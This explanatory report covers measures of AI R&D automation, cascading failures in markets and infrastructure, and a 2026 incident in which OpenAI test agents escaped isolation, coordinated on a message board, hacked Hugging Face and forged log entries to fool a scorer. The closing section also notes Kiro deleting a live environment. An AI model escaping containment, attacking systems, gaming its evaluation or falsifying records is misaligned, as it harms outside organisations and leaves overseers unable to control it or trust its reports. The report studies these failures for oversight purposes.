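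Each company chose what to count and did the counting itself. Anthropic counts lines entering its production codebase that it can trace to Claude. It calls this count conservative because it can't trace every line and because other programs, not people, generated some of the rest. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites the 50% figure for Google. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives the later Google figure and says that OpenAI also reports at least 75%. The companies share no definition of "new code", so these percentages can't be used to rank them.

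### What it means for Claude to lead

The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached at least AL3 by August, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

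Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. It had checked for bias towards Claude when it compared the models' research decisions with those of its staff. In 127 cases where the researcher's next step was strong, a Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore didn't favour Claude regardless of quality, but choosing between two next steps is simpler than working out from office messages who led a project.

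The scale itself may account for some of the steep rise. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved all of them across it within a few months.

Supervision at AL4 can also be limited. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person has to steer the work and approve the output but doesn't have to understand it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action, and that month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

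OpenAI describes its progress by the kind of task its agents can do. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. This ratio and the 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI uses for coding inference measure how much agents work, not how valuable the work is.

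### From code to uplift

Suppose a team spends half its time coding, and Claude then does 80% of that work without using any human time. If the team needs no more code than before, it saves 40% of its time and can get at most 1.67 times as much done. If it instead uses the saved time to produce eight times as much code, Claude's share of the code may still be 80%. That share therefore doesn't determine how much more the team gets done.

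The amount of code is more informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates uplift from it with a standard economic formula:

uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

With eight times as much code and half of researchers' time spent coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for thinking. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding and more time thinking, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough.

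The weak point in Kwa's estimate is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with important code, lowers his estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

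METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes unimportant tasks quick to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic. An engineer thought they would have taken a person four years, so the gain in speed was enormous, but nobody would have spent that long on them.

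Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

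Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, which asked about output on projects they would have pursued anyway and so should exclude some low-value extra work. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to have helped as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It gives a low-confidence estimate equivalent to a 1.55-fold speedup. Anthropic's earlier surveys were weaker still. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one in a risk report, and recommended a larger sample and more precise questions.

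Records of agents' work could replace some of this guesswork. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they cover only tasks where people had used the agent. If such tasks had filled a fifth of someone's week, doing them 13 times as fast would raise total output by only about 23%.

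### From uplift to the pace of progress

Faster researchers still need compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research estimates that the speed of algorithmic research rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with experimental compute to the power of 0.45. It attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and one-third to training compute. The table shows the results of applying the formula to each estimate of uplift, with compute held fixed. Redwood Research calculated only the last row.

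| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, highest median | 2 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |

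The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would put the last figure between 1.3 and 2.1.

Anthropic estimated that AI would double the pace of progress only if uplift were about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research estimates that a total uplift of about 5.3-fold would be enough, so the two disagree about how much warning a fourfold uplift would give. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its estimate.

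### Whether progress has sped up

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If AI had doubled that pace for half a year, the score would now be about seven points above the trend, which would be easy to see. A 1.2-fold speed-up would have added only about one and a half points, little more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The steady trend is therefore evidence against a sustained doubling across the industry, but not against the smaller effects in the table. The trend could also be steady because AI's help is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

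Anthropic reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete half the time, now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Its examples are Claude Opus 3 at four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. Those three points alone would give a doubling time of 2.7 months in the first year and four months in the second, which is a slowdown rather than an acceleration. The result depends so much on the choice of models that many more points are needed to establish a trend.

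The task length at which a new model fails half the time has become hard to measure. METR could say only that this length was "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. The estimate requires enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results, and a much better model might score about the same.

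Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a sustained doubling caused by AI. In April 2026 the company said that Mythos Preview fell "well short" of this and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Part of its argument was that earlier models must have caused any acceleration visible in Mythos Preview's scores, so the acceleration didn't count against the new model. Redwood Research considers this backward, because a more capable model should speed up research even more. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold either and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

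The company's position has since become harder to defend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, mostly due to AI, is also compatible with a doubling. The estimate doesn't contradict the steadier ECI trend, because that trend follows the best model from any company, while METR studied one company and saw internal evidence.

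But METR's result is hard to reconcile with the low estimates of uplift. If AI caused all the acceleration, uplift would have to be about 4.7 according to Redwood Research's formula, or 2.8 if the acceleration was only 1.5-fold, the bottom of METR's range. Uplift may have grown since the spring surveys, or the formula may underestimate how much progress faster researchers can make with the same compute.

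A doubling due to AI could make research dangerously fast, but so could growth in compute, which Kwa points out doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, algorithmic research would be about five times as fast, with AI labour contributing only a doubling.

### What outside observers would need

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures because no single one tracks automation or its effects well. One is how companies divide their compute among research activities, and another is the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of staff. Calculations of how strongly AI research feeds back on itself lack both figures. Outsiders can estimate the division of compute from public sources. The researchers suggest that companies report commercially sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry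 totals.

Other measures concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and people relieved of routine coding have more time to check results. It could also widen it by producing more work to review while researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code. To find out which is happening, companies could:

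- record how much time researchers spend on oversight
- count faults in AI-written work according to how closely anyone had checked it
- instruct an agent to sabotage an experiment and see whether the usual safeguards catch it
- list the actions that agents may take without human approval

The measures are most useful together, because greater use of AI in important decisions would be more worrying if faults in its work were also increasing. Companies could also compare automation in safety research with automation in the rest of their work. Anthropic has published one such comparison. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion. Compute is an imperfect guide, since some safety research needs more human time than machine time.

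Bodkin and colleagues object that a company can't tell from such measures when to stop. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of automation would make it limit its research, and neither measures whether staff understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could.

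## When automated systems in markets, grids and clouds fail together: the case reports

Agents that amplify one another's mistakes in an experiment harm nobody outside it, but they could do serious damage in a power grid or a stock market. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that engineers can't design away every accident in a system that meets two conditions:

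- Complex interaction: parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't immediately see.
- Tight coupling: one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in.

Perrow thought either condition alone was manageable. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can wait until someone fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts affect one another. When a system meets both conditions, an extra safeguard can add to the danger because it is another part that may interact with the rest. Perrow classified systems by judgement rather than measurement, and other researchers replied that aircraft carriers meet both conditions and have few serious accidents. But connecting AI to infrastructure could strengthen both conditions, since agents choose actions that nobody listed in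 advance and carry them out faster than people can follow.

### How two networks bring each other down

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, showed mathematically how dependence between two networks can turn a partial failure into a complete one. (Nature published the final version in 2010.) Their example is a power network and the communication network that controls it. Each power station needs one computer to control it, and each computer needs one station for electricity. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. A failure then spreads in steps:

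1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that depend on them lose power.
2. The loss of those stations cuts others off from the main power network. They stop too, along with their computers.
3. The loss of those computers splits the communication network. Computers outside its main cluster stop working, and so do the stations they control.
4. This splits the power network again, and the failures pass back and forth until no more parts break away.

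The table shows two cascades in very large networks where stations and computers have an average of four links within their own network. The figures are additional calculations using Buldyrev and colleagues' formulas.

| Stage | Still working if 35% fail at first | Still working if 40% fail at first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
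| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

The threshold lies just below 39%. About 31% of the system survives if the share of stations that fail at first is slightly below this threshold, but none survives if it is slightly above. A single network with the same links would stop failing after the first stage. Its main cluster would shrink smoothly as damage increased, disappearing only when 75% of the network's parts had failed. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

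The cascade on the right would also mislead anyone watching it. Between the sixth and ninth stages, each stage removes only about 1.5% of the system, so the failure seems to be dying out, but the last two stages then remove 18%.

A single network with a few highly connected hubs usually survives random failures well, because most failures hit less important parts. But when two networks depend on each other, such hubs make them more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected part of the other and fail when that part does.

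Real infrastructure is less fragile than this model, which assumes random links, no repairs and no backups at any station. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers networks that only partly depend on each other. If enough stations can run without their computers, the system declines gradually instead of collapsing abruptly. The model is too simplified to measure how close any actual grid is to collapse, but it shows why a manual fallback is valuable even if operators rarely use it.

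### Thirteen minutes of selling

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports an investigation by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous. At 2:32 p.m., the investment firm Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, according to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

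WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule would work well if high volume meant that many people wanted to buy. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts, sold them, and then passed them among themselves. If such trading raised the volume from 20,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 3,600 contracts a minute instead of 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared.

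By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), found that investors reducing their holdings had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing theirs had bought only about 50,000. The selling also spread to the stock market as some traders bought the cheaper futures and sold SPY, a fund that follows the same index, or the shares themselves. In four and a half minutes, the E-Mini fell 5% and SPY 6%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Unfilled orders to buy SPY fell to a quarter of their morning level.

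A five-second trading pause stopped the fall in futures. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, said that just before the pause, sales of only 1,100 contracts in about half a second pushed the price down 12.75 points, and the gap between the best prices for buying and selling briefly widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. The exchange's software automatically halted trading at 2:45:28. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the rally that followed. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. Individual shares took longer to recover, and exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

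Regulators then extended automatic pauses to individual shares. From June 2010, exchanges halted trading in an S&P 500 company for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this rule with one that blocks trades outside a moving price band. The SEC also banned stub quotes, which are offers to trade at absurd prices such as one cent. CME Group had asked regulators to eliminate them. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule, proposed before the crash, that requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive financial risk.

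### A broker that couldn't stop its own orders

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that a customer's order was complete, and never retested the old code. In July 2012, a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new software, which reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg.

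On 1 August, the eighth server received customers' orders with the switch turned on. It kept sending orders to the market even after it had bought or sold enough. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the server. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

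Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't show the applicable limits and lagged when volume was high. Knight also had no automatic control to stop orders when the company's total exposure grew too large.

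The technology team then suspected the new software and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The team was trying to repair the system while it traded and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. The damage continued until Knight managed to stop sending orders.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The next major rule on technology failures, Regulation SCI in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading platforms to test their systems and report serious faults, but it doesn't generally cover brokers such as Knight.

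### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting

Automated systems can also cause harm while working as their owners want. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations with local competitors increased their margins after adopting it, but stations without them did not. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

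Nobody publishes a list of stations that use such software, so the economists inferred its use from four signs: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two signs changed abruptly within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations. Stations that choose new software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand, since headquarters often help to pay for new technology.

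The estimated rise in margins changed between versions of the study. Assad's working paper reported an average rise of 9%, and 28% in markets where both of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The published abstract gives no percentage. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), summarising the version the journal had accepted, reports about 15% on average and almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted it. Margins are only a small part of the price of petrol.

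After adopting the software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This discourages competition, as a hypothetical example shows. Two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents, so each earns €80 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent, it sells 1,500 litres and earns €105 an hour until the other matches the cut, after which both earn €70. Over a twelve-hour day, the first station gains €90 from the cut if the other takes six hours to match it, but loses about €117 if the other takes five minutes. Software that reacts fast enough can therefore keep prices high without the stations communicating.

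Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. Most competition laws forbid companies from agreeing on prices but not from independently adopting software, even if the software learns to avoid price wars. Clark and Ershov also can't tell whether rivals used the same program or different ones. The difference matters to regulators because a shared program might coordinate its customers directly, but banning shared programs wouldn't help if different programs learned the same strategy.

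### Where AI sits in infrastructure by 2026

The computers that operate pumps, generators and production lines are called operational technology. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries published guidance on adding AI to them, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to the guidance, companies mostly use small predictive models near the machinery to detect unusual readings, balance loads or estimate when a part will need maintenance. They typically use language models and agents in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

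This separation limits what a faulty agent can reach, but it may be weakening. Manufacturers increasingly build AI into industrial devices, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to function. CISA and its partners warn that AI decisions could raise the risk of cascading failures by coupling actions more tightly. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, the first stage of the dependence argument. Their main recommendations are:

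- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- A person should remain involved when AI actively controls equipment.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control.
- Plants should send data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems permanent access.
- Operators should be able to turn off AI features that a manufacturer has built in.

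A fallback to manual control removes the kind of dependence that causes the cascade that Buldyrev and colleagues describe. But the guidance is voluntary, and its examples include potential as well as established uses, so it is better evidence of what the agencies fear than of how many plants follow their advice.

In finance, the main concern is that many firms may rely on the same models. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make firms trade in similar ways and deepen a crisis. Suppose each of 50 firms uses a model that has a 2% chance of wrongly selling on a given day. If the models err independently, the chance that ten or more firms sell together is about one in 20 million. If all 50 use the same model and receive the same data, there is a 2% chance that every firm sells. In both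 cases, an average of one firm a day makes the mistake, so testing each firm separately would not reveal the difference.

The best-documented dispute over an outage involving an AI agent concerns AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon confirmed to Reuters that the outage affected a cost-management feature.

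Amazon blames user error, in the form of access controls that gave too much permission, and argues that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action and also have permissions it should not have had. Employees told the newspaper about a second outage involving another AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that this second outage affected AWS is entirely false.

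A similar dispute followed outages in Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed incorrect advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal page. On that account, requiring human approval would not have been enough, because the engineer still acted on the incorrect advice.

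Even on the newspaper's account, the Kiro outage was a local failure of permissions and review, much smaller than Knight's. None of this resembles a cascade through essential services. In response, Amazon required a second person to review any change to live systems before it was made, much like the check that the SEC thought could have saved Knight.

### Who can switch the system off

The pause in the Flash Crash worked because every E-Mini trade passed through one exchange, which could stop them all. Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate, so the decision depended on a rule that people had written beforehand. A five-second break in futures trading also does little harm, whereas a hospital or power grid that depends on AI might fail during a much longer one if it had no manual fallback. No organisation can pause all AI development in a similar way.

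A switch also works only if someone knows when to use it and wants to. Knight could disconnect its servers, but it had no clear rule for doing so. Each German petrol station's owner could go back to setting prices by hand, but had no reason to give up higher profits. The petrol stations are the closest of the three cases to a gradual loss of control, because nothing broke and customers had little way of knowing why they were paying more. The example is still mild, since governments could change the law or test the software.

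None of these systems redesigned itself between accidents, which gave investigators time to understand them. The final report on the Flash Crash took almost five months, the SEC's order on Knight took over 14 months, and the first results on German petrol stations appeared about three years after the software spread. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, a report as slow as the Knight order would describe a system two generations old, and one as slow as the petrol study would describe a system about six generations old. Repairs based on such reports might not suit the newer systems.

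Some safeguards depend less on understanding the system they restrain. The exchange's pause reacted to prices, so it would have worked the same way whichever program was selling. A cap on Knight's total exposure could have blocked the orders before anyone knew that Power Peg was sending them. Such limits can keep working as AI improves, if the AI can't find a way around them.

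## Agents acting outside their limits, and attempts to slow down: the record of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart from one another and off the internet got around those limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could exploit weaknesses in software. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted the test, called ExploitGym, to measure their full abilities. Over about two and a half days, agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's systems, with the research model driving most of the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of its software.

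OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and logs.

### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in May, during training. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal service that supplied software to many agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. The table is based on OpenAI's account of what happened next.

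| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the board | Around this time, one team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrative control of the service | Traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they found |
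| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |
| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

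The link came to light almost by accident. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. That contrast supports the argument that AI can act faster than people can respond. But one of OpenAI's teams had seen forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack, and responders had known about the message board for two weeks. OpenAI had enough time to act, but its incident-response leaders didn't realise how much the agents were communicating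 or why it mattered. The company acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's staff didn't end the attack either. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. Even after OpenAI knew what had happened, it took time to find every copy of the model. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

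### Why the agents attacked

METR's investigators concluded from the logs that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026), had said the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could exploit the software in the required way. Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task without breaking in. They didn't submit these strings, because they had read a paper about the test and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They then spent days looking for a way to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of how the check worked.

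OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents could have passed the test without the attack, by submitting the strings they already had.

The main evidence of the agents' motives is the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the other agents. At least one refused. In a passage that a reader quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, that agent called another's activity malicious and decided not to take part.

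METR found faked entries in 96 of about 1,300 agent logs. All the faked entries looked like small tests, though METR can't rule out that it missed better forgeries. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions rather than their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read the reasoning. Written reasoning can still mislead, but this makes it somewhat more reliable than the rest of the log.

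The agents were trying to get a passing score, which is close to what their training had rewarded. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought power or independence for its own sake. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A stronger barrier might have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed the agents' goal.

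### What the group could do that its members couldn't

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. About 1,200 of them found the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

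One agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. The group also developed rules for sharing equipment, with messages such as "STOP" and "VETO", but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

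Some of the group's experiments made sense only because other agents could use the results shared on the board. For example, an agent might deliberately break the software it was supposed to attack, to see what the system would replace it with. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its own task, so an agent working alone had no reason to try. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them to volunteer.

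METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together, and it comes from a much larger scale than the laboratory studies of agent groups. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR can't say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

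The cooperation also came partly from training, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It trained the model during the weeks when the first message board existed, and agents running on that model created the second board after OpenAI closed the first. The timing suggests that the agents had learned in training to look for one another, though neither report proves it. If so, an accident in one training environment changed how the model behaved in later tests, and repairing the environment didn't undo the change.

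On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that agents had left in OpenAI's systems in the earlier attacks, and used them to regain administrative control. Retraining the first model would not have prevented this, because the second model got the keys and code from systems that both models used, not through its weights or training data.

METR's report has important gaps. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover, which excluded the events in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the logs, although they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says any important removals are marked in the text. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent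 root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### Other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners.

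Some of the incidents involved the US government. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found access keys for data at the US Department of Education but collected only public information. Others copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

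In November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

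These figures don't show how often agents act outside their limits. A single test can involve tens of thousands of agents, so 80 cases may be a tiny fraction of all runs, but one case involved 700 agents at once. The number of known incidents rose after July because companies began looking for them. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its past records since the attack and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

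None of the known cases disrupted an essential service. In November, technology failures affected the US aviation authority, an airline, a bank and Microsoft, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies involved reported no evidence of malicious AI.

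The computer scientist Stuart Russell described events like the July attack as significant losses of control and warned that similar ones could happen in financial markets, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The term fits the behavior of OpenAI's agents over several days in July, but not the course of AI development as a whole.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

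On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. The company had also stopped using its most advanced models internally for work in which they could run code or reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many tasks were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and that OpenAI was moving safety research first. OpenAI said the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

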